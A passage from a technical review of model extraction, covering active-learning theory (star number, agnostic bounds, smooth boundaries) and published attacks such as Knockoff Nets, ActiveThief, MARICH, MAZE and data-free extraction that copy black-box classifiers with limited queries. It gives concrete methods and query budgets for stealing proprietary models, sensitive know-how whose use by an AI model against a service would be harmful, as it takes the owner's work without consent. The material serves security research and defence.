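With many features, one yes may not be enough. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* considers normally distributed inputs with d features, a target that answers yes to a fraction p of them, and a copier that can only label inputs from a pool of m random ones. The copier needs at least about d/(p log m) labels to get the error down to p/2. With 1,000 features, a yes rate of 1% and a pool of a million inputs, that is about 7,000 labels. Random inputs with many features lie almost at right angles to one another, so the first yes gives little information about where the next one is. The average of the yes inputs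 points clearly in the direction of the target's weights only after the copier has collected about d of them.

If the copier can construct its own inputs, the number of queries it needs falls to about 1/p plus d times a power of log(1/ε). If it can also get a few random examples labeled yes from elsewhere, such as an existing data set, the 1/p term disappears.

A copier can also find a yes from a linear target quickly by scaling up random inputs. Suppose the target flags 1% of normally distributed inputs, which puts its boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. If the copier multiplies a random input by 100, the boundary is only 0.0233 standard deviations away on the new scale, and the input has a 49% chance of being flagged. A couple of such queries will usually find a yes. The method fails if a little noise makes answers to distant inputs meaningless, if the service limits the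 range of inputs, as with pixels, or if the yes region is closed on all sides, like the interval.

### The star number

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, asked which families allow large savings for every target and every distribution of inputs. The answer depends on a quantity they call the *star number*, s. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the family contains a central model and, for each input in the set, another model that differs from the central one on that input but agrees with it on the rest of the set.

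| Family | Star number |
|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 2 |
| Intervals at least 0.001 wide, between 0 and 1 | 2,000 to 2,002 |
| Intervals of any width | infinite |
| Linear classifiers with two or more features | infinite |

For intervals, the central model can be one that answers "no" to all the chosen inputs, and each of the other models is a tiny interval around one of them. In the realisable case, leaving out constants, the number of labels needed in the worst case lies between

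max( min(s, 1/ε), d, log(1/ε) ) and min( s, d/ε, sd/log s ) · log(1/ε)

If the star number s is finite, the number of labels needed eventually grows only like log(1/ε), although it can still be large when s is large. If s is infinite, the number grows at least like 1/ε, as in passive learning. Hanneke and Yang also proved that the disagreement coefficient and most similar measures equal the star number in the worst case.

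By this standard, active learning saves almost nothing on linear classifiers. If 1,000 inputs sit on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999, so a copier limited to these inputs may have to request nearly every label to find the only yes. The formula d log(1/ε) applies when the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around a boundary that passes through the origin, which rules this case out.

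Knowing the boundary's possible directions in advance also reduces the number of queries needed. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that if there are D possible directions, labelling n inputs takes a number of queries proportional to D + log n. For rules that compare a single feature with a threshold, this becomes d + log n, where d is the number of features. With 20 features and a million inputs, both terms are about 20.

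### Pools and constructed inputs

A copier who can construct inputs is not limited to the circle and can query the four corners of a square drawn around it. If the target's line crosses the square, at least one corner lies on each side of the line, so these queries find both a yes and a no, however few of the 1,000 inputs get a yes. The line crosses two sides of the square, and 20 bisection queries on each locate the crossings to within a millionth of the square's width, for a total of 44 queries.

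Wang and Dughmi prove a stronger result for straight boundaries in a plane. When the learner can construct its own inputs, the number of queries it needs grows only like log(1/ε) for any distribution, so the star number no longer determines that number. Intervals remain hard to learn because a line segment has no corners that help locate a tiny interval.

They also give a family of functions made of four straight pieces, for which the number of queries needed to find the target grows like a power of 1/ε. Someone who already knew the target could confirm the labels of any set of inputs with two queries, so the difficulty is in the search, as it is when yes answers are rare.

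For boundaries through the origin, Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, determined when a large pool works as well as constructed inputs. Two conditions are sufficient:

- No flat surface through the origin contains a positive share of the inputs.
- Every range of directions, taken together with the opposite range, contains some inputs.

The number of labels is then close to d log(1/ε). If either condition fails, some distributions require a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, even if the pool is unlimited. No fixed number of unlabelled examples is enough for all distributions that meet the conditions, and the number Sharma's method uses is exponential in the number of features even when the directions are spread evenly.

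### When no model in the family fits

So far, the family has contained the target. Often it doesn't, for example when a copier fits a linear surrogate to a neural network. Let ν be the error of the best model in the family. No surrogate from that family can have a fidelity above 1 − ν, so ε now means the *excess error*, the amount by which the surrogate's error exceeds ν. The costs become proportional to

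- d(ν + ε)/ε<sup>2</sup> for passive learning, and
- dθν<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> for active learning, plus lower-order terms.

The active formula follows from the passive one. Once the copier has reduced the error to about ν, the remaining candidates disagree only in a region that holds about θν of the inputs. In the worst case, all the best model's mistakes are in this region, so its error rate there is ν/(θν) = 1/θ. An overall excess error of ε corresponds to ε/(θν) inside the region. Substituting these two values into the passive formula gives d · (1/θ) · (θν/ε)<sup>2</sup> = dθν<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>.

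The table shows the leading terms for d = 64 and a best error of 5%, ignoring constants.

| Excess error | Passive | Active, θ = 2 | Active, without θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38,400 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 0.001 | 3,264,000 | 320,000 | 160,000 |

Reducing the excess error tenfold now takes about a hundred times as many labels with either approach. Active learning still needs fewer labels, but only by a roughly constant factor of 1/(θν), which is 10 in this example. With θ = 20, the factor would be 1 and active learning would save no labels.

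For almost two decades, researchers didn't know whether the factor θ was necessary. In 2025, *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* still summarised earlier work as showing that, without assumptions about the labels, active learning generally can't do much better than passive learning. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) avoids θ with an algorithm that competes with the best possible one for each pair of family and distribution, but for some pairs even the best algorithm gains little.

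Hanneke settled the question in 2025 in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*. The optimal leading term is always smaller than the passive one, by a factor proportional to ν, and contains neither θ nor any similar measure. The last column of the table shows this improvement. Lower-order terms remain, and one can't be removed, since Hanneke and Yang proved that the number of labels needed is always at least proportional to min(s, 1/ε).

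The factor ν helps little when the best model is poor. Suppose the family contains only two surrogates, "always yes" and "always no", and the target answers "yes" on either 51% or 49% of the inputs, in a pattern too irregular to predict. The copier needs about 6,800 labels to pick the better surrogate with 95% confidence, however it chooses its queries. The answers contain no noise, but a target outside the family has the same effect as noise. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy attribute the general result to Matti Kääriäinen, who proved in 2006 that the number of labels needed can be proportional to 1/ε<sup>2</sup> even with deterministic labels and a family of only two models.

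Their own remedy is to let the surrogate decline to answer, at a price slightly below the average loss of a random guess, which is 0.5. If the price is 0.5 − p, the number of labels is proportional to

(dθ/p<sup>2</sup>) log<sup>2</sup>(d/(pεδ))

where θ is the disagreement coefficient at an error of ε/p. The dependence on 1/ε<sup>2</sup> is gone, but with a price of 0.49 the factor 1/p<sup>2</sup> is 10,000, so the method saves labels only when ε is much smaller than 0.01. A price of 0.25 makes the factor 16. For a copier, declining could mean forwarding the difficult inputs to the target and paying for them, which suits someone who wants to cut a bill but not someone who needs a complete copy.

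### Boundaries that are merely smooth

A copier who knows nothing about the target's form may assume only that its boundary is smooth. Suppose there are ten features between 0 and 1, and the target answers "yes" when the tenth exceeds some Lipschitz function of the other nine. A Lipschitz function's value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs.

*An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes a strategy by Rui Castro for this case. The copier divides the space of the first nine features into cells of width h. In each cell it picks one line along the tenth feature, uses bisection to find where the boundary crosses it, and assumes the boundary has that height across the whole cell. The error is proportional to h. There are (1/h)<sup>9</sup> cells, or a billion for h = 0.1, and each needs a few queries.

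A passive learner needs about 1/h random inputs in each cell before one lands close enough to the boundary, or about (1/h)<sup>10</sup> labels in total. Halving the error takes 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times as many labels for a passive learner and 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 times as many for an active one. Castro and Nowak (2007), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, showed that their rates for boundaries of this form can't be improved if the density of the inputs is bounded above and below.

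| Features | Labels to halve the error, passive | Labels to halve the error, active | Error after a million labels, passive | Error after a million labels, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | × 8 | × 4 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | × 1,024 | × 512 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

These figures ignore constants and the few bisection steps per cell. Choosing queries lets the copier bisect along one dimension, but it still has to cover the others cell by cell. That leaves one dimension to cover when there are two features and nine when there are ten.

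A smoother boundary allows wider cells. If the function's slope also changes gradually, the copier can fit a sloping surface in each cell, and halving the error takes about 45 times as many labels with passive learning and 23 times as many with active learning. Assuming a flat boundary helps far more, since with ten features the number of labels needed is then close to 10 log(1/ε).

### A fixed, deterministic target

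Much of the theory of active learning deals with human labellers or measurements that sometimes give wrong answers. A hidden classifier usually gives the same answer to the same query every time, unless its owner adds noise on purpose. When it does, the copier never has to repeat a query or average the answers, and any term in the number of labels needed that is proportional to 1/ε<sup>2</sup> comes from the family of classifiers the copier chose.

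A larger surrogate family usually has a smaller ν but a larger d. For example, a linear surrogate might have d = 64 and a best error of 5%, while a flexible one has d = 10,000 and can match the target exactly. To reach a total disagreement of 6%, the linear surrogate needs about 1,600 labels by the active formula without θ, and the flexible one needs d log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.06), or about 41,000. The flexible surrogate reaches 4% with about 46,000 labels and 1% with about 66,000, while the linear one cannot get below 5% with any number of labels.

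The figures for the flexible surrogate assume that θ is small. If θ is as large as 1/ε, choosing queries brings no advantage and the passive formula d/ε applies, which gives 250,000 labels at ε = 4% and a million at ε = 1%. A copier who uses a neural network usually can't tell in advance which of these estimates is more accurate.

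## Copying neural networks with few queries

A copier of a linear classifier can enclose the version space in an ellipsoid and cut it with each answer, but nothing similar works for neural networks. ResNet-34, the most common target in the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, has about 21 million parameters. A label naming one of ten classes carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 10 = 3.3 bits, so 45,000 labels carry at most 150,000 bits, less than a hundredth of a bit per parameter. A huge number of networks fit all those answers, and the copier can't calculate how many of them another query would rule out.

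In the worst case, copying a network takes impractically many queries even when the target returns its logits. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k whose output is nonzero on at most a fraction p<sup>−k</sup> of the inputs, where p is the number of values a feature can take. As with the hidden interval, but in more dimensions, the copier has to find this region, which can take about p<sup>k</sup> queries. With pixels that take 256 values and a network 12 neurons wide, k is 4 and the search takes up to 4.3 billion queries.

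Networks trained for ordinary tasks are far easier to copy, because two networks that learn the same task from similar data already agree on most natural inputs. Copiers therefore train a surrogate by distillation on the answers they can get, and their methods differ mainly in where the queries come from.

### Public images

Knockoff Nets, published in 2019 by Tribhuvanesh Orekondy, Bernt Schiele and Mario Fritz, is the simplest method. In its basic form, the copier sends the target a random selection from a large collection of pictures and trains a surrogate on the scores that come back.

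In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) repeated the method on a classifier of Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. The target labelled 78.4% of the test images correctly, and after 10,000 queries the surrogate labelled 78.1% correctly. But the surrogate had started from weights already trained on ImageNet, and the same network reached only 20.1% when it started from random weights. Against a stronger target with 85.2% accuracy, a surrogate that started from random weights reached 29.7% with 100,000 ImageNet pictures.

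The copy's accuracy also depends on which pictures the copier sends. *D-ADD* (2025) calls Knockoff Nets a strong baseline when the public pictures resemble the target's training data in content or distribution. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives an example where they don't. The target classified microscope images of tissue with 85.7% accuracy. The copier sent everyday photographs and medical images of another kind, and the surrogates reached only 35% to 40% accuracy.

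Labels are also much less useful than scores when the queries are unrelated pictures. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) collects earlier results on CIFAR-10. In one, Atli and colleagues sent 100,000 unrelated pictures to a target with 94.6% accuracy. A surrogate trained on the scores reached 88.2%, and one trained on the labels reached 53.6%.

### Public images, actively chosen

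ActiveThief, a 2020 method by Soham Pal and colleagues, also uses public pictures but picks them in rounds by active learning. Oliynyk and colleagues list its published fidelity on CIFAR-10 as 64.2% after 10,000 labels, 78.4% after 30,000 and 85.0% after 120,000. With scores instead of labels, it reached 77.3% after 10,000 queries, so labels needed about three times as many queries for a similar result.

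MARICH, a 2023 method by Pratik Karmakar and Debabrota Basu, needs only labels and combines several rules. In each round it passes the public data through three filters:

1. It keeps the inputs on which the surrogate's scores have the highest entropy.
2. It groups these by the gradient of that entropy and keeps a varied subset, so that the batch doesn't consist of near-duplicates.
3. It keeps those closest to earlier queries on which the surrogate was most wrong.

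The copier sends the remaining inputs to the target and retrains the surrogate on all the answers so far. Unlike uncertainty sampling, the last filter takes into account where the target has already disagreed with the surrogate.

### Inputs grown from a small seed set

A copier with only a few suitable inputs can make more by altering them. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues did this in 2017 with fewer than 10,000 queries, using only the target's labels. They trained a surrogate on a small seed set, used it to find small changes that would move each input towards the surrogate's decision boundary, sent the changed inputs to the target and retrained the surrogate with the new labels. They wanted the surrogate mainly for finding inputs that the target would misclassify, which requires its boundary to match the target's closely near real inputs.

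Later tests of this idea on CIFAR-10 have been less encouraging. Oliynyk and colleagues applied a similar method to computer-generated pictures, using three target models and five query budgets. In 9 of the 15 combinations, the altered pictures produced lower fidelity than the same number of unaltered ones.

*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) expands a seed set of tabular records, since large public collections of such data are often unavailable. It makes four copies of each seed record, flips some of the yes-or-no features at random, and passes the results through MARICH's three filters. The target networks had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and returned only labels. The table shows the fidelity of the surrogates.

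| Records | Features | Seed records | 1,000 queries | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 446 | 150 | 47.4% | 76.9% | 91.3% | – |
| Purchase | 600 | 1,000 | – | 59.2% | 72.7% | 96.2% |
| Texas Hospital | 6,170 | 1,000 | – | 54.8% | 78.0% | 88.6% |

These are large numbers of queries for small networks. The location classifier learned from 1,600 records, so reaching 91.3% fidelity took more than 60 queries per training record, and reaching 96.2% for the purchase classifier took 100. The targets' many mistakes probably made copying harder. The researchers deliberately overfitted the targets, which had 30 or 100 classes to choose from and mislabeled 34% to 46% of new records. A surrogate can learn those mistakes only from the target's answers, not by learning the task itself.

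### Inputs from a generator

Two methods from 2021, MAZE by Sanjay Kariyappa and colleagues and data-free model extraction by Jean-Baptiste Truong and colleagues, need no real inputs. The copier trains a second network, a generator, which turns random numbers into images. Training adjusts the generator to produce images on which surrogate and target disagree, and adjusts the surrogate to agree with the target on those images. This keeps directing queries toward the surrogate's remaining mistakes, much as a committee does in active learning.

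To improve the generator, the copier must know how a small change in an image would change the target's scores. The copier can't calculate this without the target's weights, so it sends slightly altered versions of the image and compares the answers, which takes many queries. On CIFAR-10, data-free extraction took 20 million queries to reach 88.1% accuracy, compared with the target's 95.5%, and MAZE took 30 million to reach 89.9%, compared with 92.3%. Oliynyk and colleagues found that methods using real images mostly send between 0.01 and 1 query per image in the target's training set, while data-free methods with query budgets in the millions send at least 100.

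Labels make the estimate harder because a small change to the input usually doesn't change the label. In the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, one later data-free method reached 84.7% accuracy using scores from 13 million queries, but only 29.6% using labels from 6 million. The best label-only result was 87.9%, after 8 million queries.

The highest fidelity so far comes from changing how the surrogate is trained. In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (2025), Xiao, Hu and colleagues ran three older methods against the same targets, which all returned scores, and then repeated them with three changes to the training. They set the surrogate's starting weights using an estimate of the target's weights, made every layer five times as wide, and finished with extra training on all the recorded answers, so that the earliest counted as much as the latest. Each pair of figures in the table gives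 the fidelity before and after these changes.

| Task | Queries, data-free methods | Data-free extraction | MAZE | Public images or texts, ActiveThief | ActiveThief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 million | 91.4% → 99.0% | 68.8% → 82.5% | 50,000 | 83.5% → 87.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 10 million | 58.6% → 94.3% | 71.5% → 96.5% | 100,000 | 78.1% → 86.3% |
| AG's News (news topics) | 20 million | 83.0% → 98.5% | 34.8% → 92.9% | 200,000 | 68.8% → 76.1% |

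Most of the improvement came from the extra width. On Fashion-MNIST, it alone raised data-free extraction from 58.6% to 92.7%, with no additional queries. In a wider layer, more neurons have a chance to start close to one of the target's neurons and then align with it.

The copier's 99.0% on CIFAR-10 is remarkable given that it had no real images, but it used 1,000 queries for every image in the training set and knew the target's design. When the surrogate had a different design, the score hardly changed on CIFAR-10 but fell from 94.3% to 82.4% on Fashion-MNIST. In this comparison ActiveThief labelled all its public data, so its selection rule could make little difference.

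Ready-made image generators have greatly reduced the number of queries needed. Oliynyk and colleagues produced pictures for the ten CIFAR-10 classes with Stable Diffusion, a public model that turns text descriptions into images. With 10,000 of these pictures and labels only, their surrogate reached a fidelity of 78.6%. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), a surrogate trained on generated images reached 84.2% accuracy with 10,000 queries and 87.8% with 200,000. These query counts are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than those of the 2021 methods. However, the generators had learned from enormous collections of real pictures, so these methods are "data-free" only in the sense that the copier didn't have to collect the pictures.

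Generated pictures can also make a copier overestimate its surrogate's fidelity, which it normally estimates from answers it has set aside. With 45,000 generated pictures, the surrogate of Oliynyk and colleagues agreed with the target on 92.9% of the pictures set aside, but on only 77.3% of real CIFAR-10 test images. With CINIC-10, a collection of real pictures similar to CIFAR-10 but harder to classify, the copier underestimated fidelity at 77.9%, when the true figure was 89.6%.

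### The ImageNet surrogate

Jagielski and colleagues tested how much a copier's own unlabelled images can reduce the number of queries. The target in their larger experiment was the classifier with 193 million parameters trained on a billion Instagram pictures. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the target's top prediction was correct for 84.2% of the images, and the correct class was among its top five predictions for 97.2%.

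The copier had the 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures without their labels. It sent the target either all of them or a random tenth (about 130,000) and received scores. It then trained two surrogates of different sizes, ResNet-50 and ResNet-200, at a temperature of 1.5. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks on the same pictures with ImageNet's own labels.

They also tried using the pictures the copier had not sent. They trained the surrogate on a second task, telling whether a picture had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The copier knows the right answer because it turned the picture, so this task needs no queries. It also teaches the network to recognise shapes that help with the main task.

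The table gives the fidelity for the five top-ranked classes.

| Surrogate | Pictures labelled | ImageNet's labels | Target's scores | ImageNet's labels and rotation | Target's scores and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 83.0% | 84.2% | 84.1% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-200 | 10% | 85.0% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 93.9% | 94.6% | – | – |
| ResNet-200 | 100% | 95.1% | 96.2% | – | – |

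Using the target's scores added about one point in every row. For the larger surrogate, the rotation task added about as much, and the two gains were roughly additive. Returning only the top five scores instead of all 1,000 made almost no difference. But labelling all the pictures instead of a tenth added about ten points, regardless of where the labels came from. When only the first choice counted, the best copy from a tenth of the pictures was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the target and 61.2% for the same kind of surrogate trained with ImageNet's labels and no rotation task.

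### The CIFAR-10 surrogate with 250 queries

The smaller experiment produced a much larger gain. The target networks returned scores, and they classified CIFAR-10 with 95.75% accuracy and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with 97.36%. The copier had all of the target's training images without their labels, 50,000 for CIFAR-10, and sent a small part of them to the target.

In ordinary training, the surrogate learned only from the images for which it had the target's answers. Jagielski and colleagues compared this with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, which learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The surrogate predicts labels for the unlabelled images, then trains on those predictions along with the target's answers. MixMatch also alters the images and uses regularisation, which helps keep the surrogate from reinforcing its early mistakes. The table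 shows the fidelity on test images from five runs of each method.

| Task | Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 96.4% | 97.5% | 97.6% |

MixMatch matched the target on more images with 250 queries than ordinary training did with 4,000. On CIFAR-10, 250 queries cover only one training image in 200.

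The copier needed fewer queries because it had unlabelled images, not because it chose its queries well. The surrogate learned from these images which pictures belong together, so a few answers were enough to name each group. MixMatch needs few labels whoever provides them, and the same 250 images with human labels would also have produced a good classifier. The copier's advantage in this experiment was having 49,750 more images from the target's own training set, which outsiders would rarely have.

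### How much the copier's own data contribute

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that the success of a copy depends mainly on whether the copier already has inputs like those the target was trained on, and that choosing queries cleverly adds little. They argue that this explains most published savings in queries.

They explain the reason with a linear target. Suppose its boundary is straight in the middle stretch, where all the customers' inputs fall. If the boundary stays straight outside that stretch, two well-placed queries anywhere reveal the part customers use, but if it bends several times outside, queries there reveal only the bends. The copier doesn't know where the customers' inputs begin and end, so it has to explore everything. In their example, the bends raise the number of values to estimate from one to five or nine, although the target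 classifies customers' inputs exactly as before.

Their measurements fit this account. A copier that sent only a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images got a surrogate with 79.2% accuracy, against 95.5% for the target. With half the images, it got 92.1%. On MNLI, a task of judging how two sentences relate, a tenth of the data gave 77.9% and half gave 81.9%, against 83.6% for the target. Adding queries from other sources raised accuracy by up to 50% when the copier had 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, but by at most 1.4% when it had half.

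The researchers then made the target give consistent but false answers when it was unsure, which happened mostly on inputs from other sources. Copiers that relied on such inputs lost most or all of their gain, and some did worse than copiers that had sent no extra queries. The change had less effect on MNLI, where even random strings of words somewhat resemble the real inputs.

Finally, Shafran and colleagues trained three surrogates on the same CIFAR-10 images, one with the target's scores, one with its labels and one with the true labels. All three learned at about the same speed and reached nearly the same accuracy. The researchers conclude that the target serves mainly as a source of labels, and that other sources are sometimes cheaper.

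That last experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the target had been trained on the same images and labels. Large networks usually fit their training labels almost perfectly, so the target's answers mostly repeated them. The answers of the Instagram-trained target, which had learned from other data, did improve on ImageNet's labels, but only by about a point of accuracy. The experiment also measured accuracy rather than fidelity. A copier who wants fidelity needs to learn the target's mistakes, which true labels don't contain.

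Whether copying saves money depends on the copier's situation. Shafran and colleagues estimate that human labels for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 to $2,400. At the 2019 prices quoted earlier, the 20 million queries of data-free extraction would have cost $2,000 at Amazon and $10,000 at Microsoft, so copying saved little or nothing. But a copier who already has the images pays $0.0001 per prediction, a four-hundredth of the $0.04 price of a human label. Shafran and colleagues accept that copying may be the cheapest option when labels require experts, as with medical images.

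Later experiments support the central claim. The table compares CIFAR-10 results from the different families. The results from 2019 to 2021 are now mainly of historical interest.

| Method | Source of queries | Answers | Queries | Result | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues (2019) | Training images, the rest used unlabelled | Scores | 250 | 88.8% fidelity | 95.8% |
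| ActiveThief (2020) | Unrelated public images | Labels | 10,000 | 64.2% fidelity | Not listed |
| Data-free extraction (2021) | Own generator | Scores | 20 million | 88.1% accuracy | 95.5% |
| MAZE (2021) | Own generator | Scores | 30 million | 89.9% accuracy | 92.3% |
| Oliynyk and colleagues (2025) | Training images | Labels | 10,000 | 91.9% fidelity | 93.6% |
| Oliynyk and colleagues (2025) | Similar images (CINIC-10) | Labels | 10,000 | 86.0% fidelity | 93.6% |
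| Oliynyk and colleagues (2025) | Stable Diffusion | Labels | 10,000 | 78.6% fidelity | 93.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues (2025) | Own generator | Scores | 50 million | 99.0% fidelity | 90.1% |

The three results of Oliynyk and colleagues are the easiest to compare because they use the same query budget, target and surrogate design. Changing only the source of the images made a difference of 13 points.

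Prior training also helps. At 1,000 labels for CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18 surrogate that started from ImageNet weights reached 82.5% fidelity, while SimpleNet, a smaller network that started from random weights, reached 51.0%. At 45,000 labels, the gap was two points. The designs differ too, so not all of the gap comes from the starting weights, but Zhang and colleagues found a still larger effect when they changed only the starting weights. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 29 don't mention which weights the surrogate started from.

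A copier can learn something about inputs it doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues removed one class from the Fashion-MNIST images they sent to the target, along with every image that the target gave more than a 10% chance of belonging to that class. The surrogate, trained on scores, still recognised 86% of the images in the missing class. When they removed eight of the ten classes the same way, it recognised only 16.9% of the images in those classes. This effect, which Hinton and colleagues also saw when they left out the 3s, depends on scores.

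### Deep active learning against random sampling

Shafran and colleagues point out that the equivalence between extraction and active learning works in both directions. If a few well-chosen queries were enough to copy a large network, the same rules for choosing them should save just as many labels when people train networks on human-labeled data. They note that the savings in ordinary training are modest. The best active learning methods they cite improve on random choice by up to 7% when they label 5% of CIFAR-10, and by up to 5% when they label 10%.

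Oliynyk and colleagues tested copying directly, comparing random choice of queries with three strategies: active learning, altered inputs near the boundary, and a combination of the two. The target was a ResNet-34 that returned only labels, and the surrogate was a ResNet-18. In the table, "chosen" gives the fidelity of whichever strategy did best, which slightly overstates the benefit of selection.

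| Queries | Training images, random | Chosen | Similar images, random | Chosen | Generated images, random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 84.2% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 66.3% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 | 88.5% | 89.2% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 91.9% | 84.7% | 86.0% | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| 20,000 | 92.4% | 92.9% | 87.5% | 88.7% | 76.2% | 78.8% |

With real images, selection added 0.5 to 1.7 points, while doubling the number of random queries from 5,000 to 10,000 added 2.5 points. Selection helped more with generated images, by up to 5.2 points, perhaps because many of them are easy and similar, so a random sample wastes more queries.

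Even these gains are uncertain. Against another target, a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, the fidelity of a surrogate trained on randomly chosen generated images fell from 72.1% at 5,000 queries to 69.2% at 20,000. More answers should not make a surrogate worse, so chance evidently shifts these results by several points, about as much as selection does.

Active selection is least reliable at the start, when the surrogate is too inaccurate to identify informative inputs. With 1,000 or 5,000 generated pictures, active learning did worse than random choice in three of the six comparisons. *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025) found the same pattern at a smaller scale, with a network trained to estimate properties of blood flow. Random choice gave the best results with 4, 8, 16 and 32 training samples, and active selection overtook it at 64 and 128.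 For a copier limited to a few hundred queries, random ones may therefore be better, although bisection on a threshold helps from the first query.

Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels needed on some tasks. *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026) reports ten runs in which a network learned to predict a numerical property of crystal designs. When the researchers labeled the designs on which the network was least certain, they needed 935 labels on average to match the error of 2,500 random ones. Both methods used matched initial samples and random seeds, which makes this a stronger comparison than most. But the network predicted numbers, so each answer carried far more information than a class label does.

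Whether active learning outperforms random sampling can depend on the measure used. In *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026), a study of car window seals, a model trained on 15,000 chosen samples explained as much of the variation in the data as one trained on 30,000 random samples. At its best point, with about 76,000 labels, active learning explained more of the variation than random sampling did with 60,000 (0.984 against 0.974), but its average error was larger (0.063 against 0.050). The choice of measure also matters when copying a classifier, because a surrogate whose training concentrated on difficult inputs may not have the highest fidelity on typical ones.

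Comparisons between separate studies are even weaker evidence. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites a finding that the reported performance of random sampling varies by as much as 13% between studies with the same data and settings. That is several times the gain from selection in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The paper recommends repeating the random baseline several times within each study, because one lucky or unlucky run can make a saving appear or disappear.

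## Why agreement stalls when a surrogate is trained on labels

Even with good queries, a surrogate seldom agrees fully with its target. When Oliynyk and colleagues trained a surrogate on 20,000 well-chosen labels for the target's own training images, it still disagreed with the target on 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, and the last 10,000 labels had raised agreement by only one percentage point. Part of this disagreement comes from the training itself, and more labels do little to reduce that part.

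### Chance in training

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Graphics processors add another source of chance, because they sum many numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (1 + 10<sup>16</sup>) − 10<sup>16</sup> comes to 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 1 + (10<sup>16</sup> − 10<sup>16</sup>) comes to 1. Most such differences are far smaller, but each training step starts from the result of the one before, so two runs that should be identical diverge.

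Jagielski and colleagues measured how much this reduces agreement when the copier has the target's answers and otherwise knows every detail of its training procedure. They used Fashion-MNIST, on which their networks were about 90% accurate. Some surrogates started from the target's initial weights, some saw the examples in the target's order, and others did both or neither. The researchers repeated each setting ten times and trained 90 surrogates in all.

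If two surrogates trained on the same answers label an input differently, chance rather than the answers determined its label. The table shows agreement on ordinary test images, on the same images with small changes designed to mislead the target, and on random noise.

| Inputs | Same initial weights and order | Same order only | Same initial weights only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
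| Altered test images | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Even when only the hardware's rounding varied, as in the first column, the models disagreed on 6.3% of the test images. Knowing just the initial weights or just the order was no better than knowing neither. The paper describes the figures both as agreement among the surrogates and as fidelity to the target. The two should be close, since the target was trained by nearly the same procedure.

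A surrogate can agree with its target on 93.4% of images and still fail to copy many of the target's mistakes. If each is right on 90% of the images and both are wrong on a share w, then both are right on 80% + w. To reach 93.4% agreement, they must give the same wrong label on 13.4% − w. That share is at least 3.4%, because w is at most 10%, and at most 6.7%, because it cannot exceed w. The surrogate therefore repeats between 34% and 67% of the target's mistakes.

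Chance mattered mainly for unusual images, where most of the disagreements occurred. When Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test images by how typical they were of their class, nearly all 90 surrogates gave the target's label on roughly the most typical half.

Their experiment supports their conclusion that even a copier with the target's exact training set can't exceed a fidelity of about 93.4%, but only for the procedure they tested, because it varied the random choices while keeping one data set and one ordinary way of training. In a preliminary test on the same data set, they raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5% by also training the surrogate to match the target's gradients, which few services return. The wider surrogates of Xiao and colleagues also reached 96.5% on Fashion-MNIST, using 10 million queries answered with scores. Methods that calculate the weights instead of training a surrogate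 avoid the problem.

Ordinary training seems to stall at a similar level elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues gave ActiveThief the target's design, initial weights, training images and optimiser settings for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the copy reached 94.25%.

### Students that do not match their teachers

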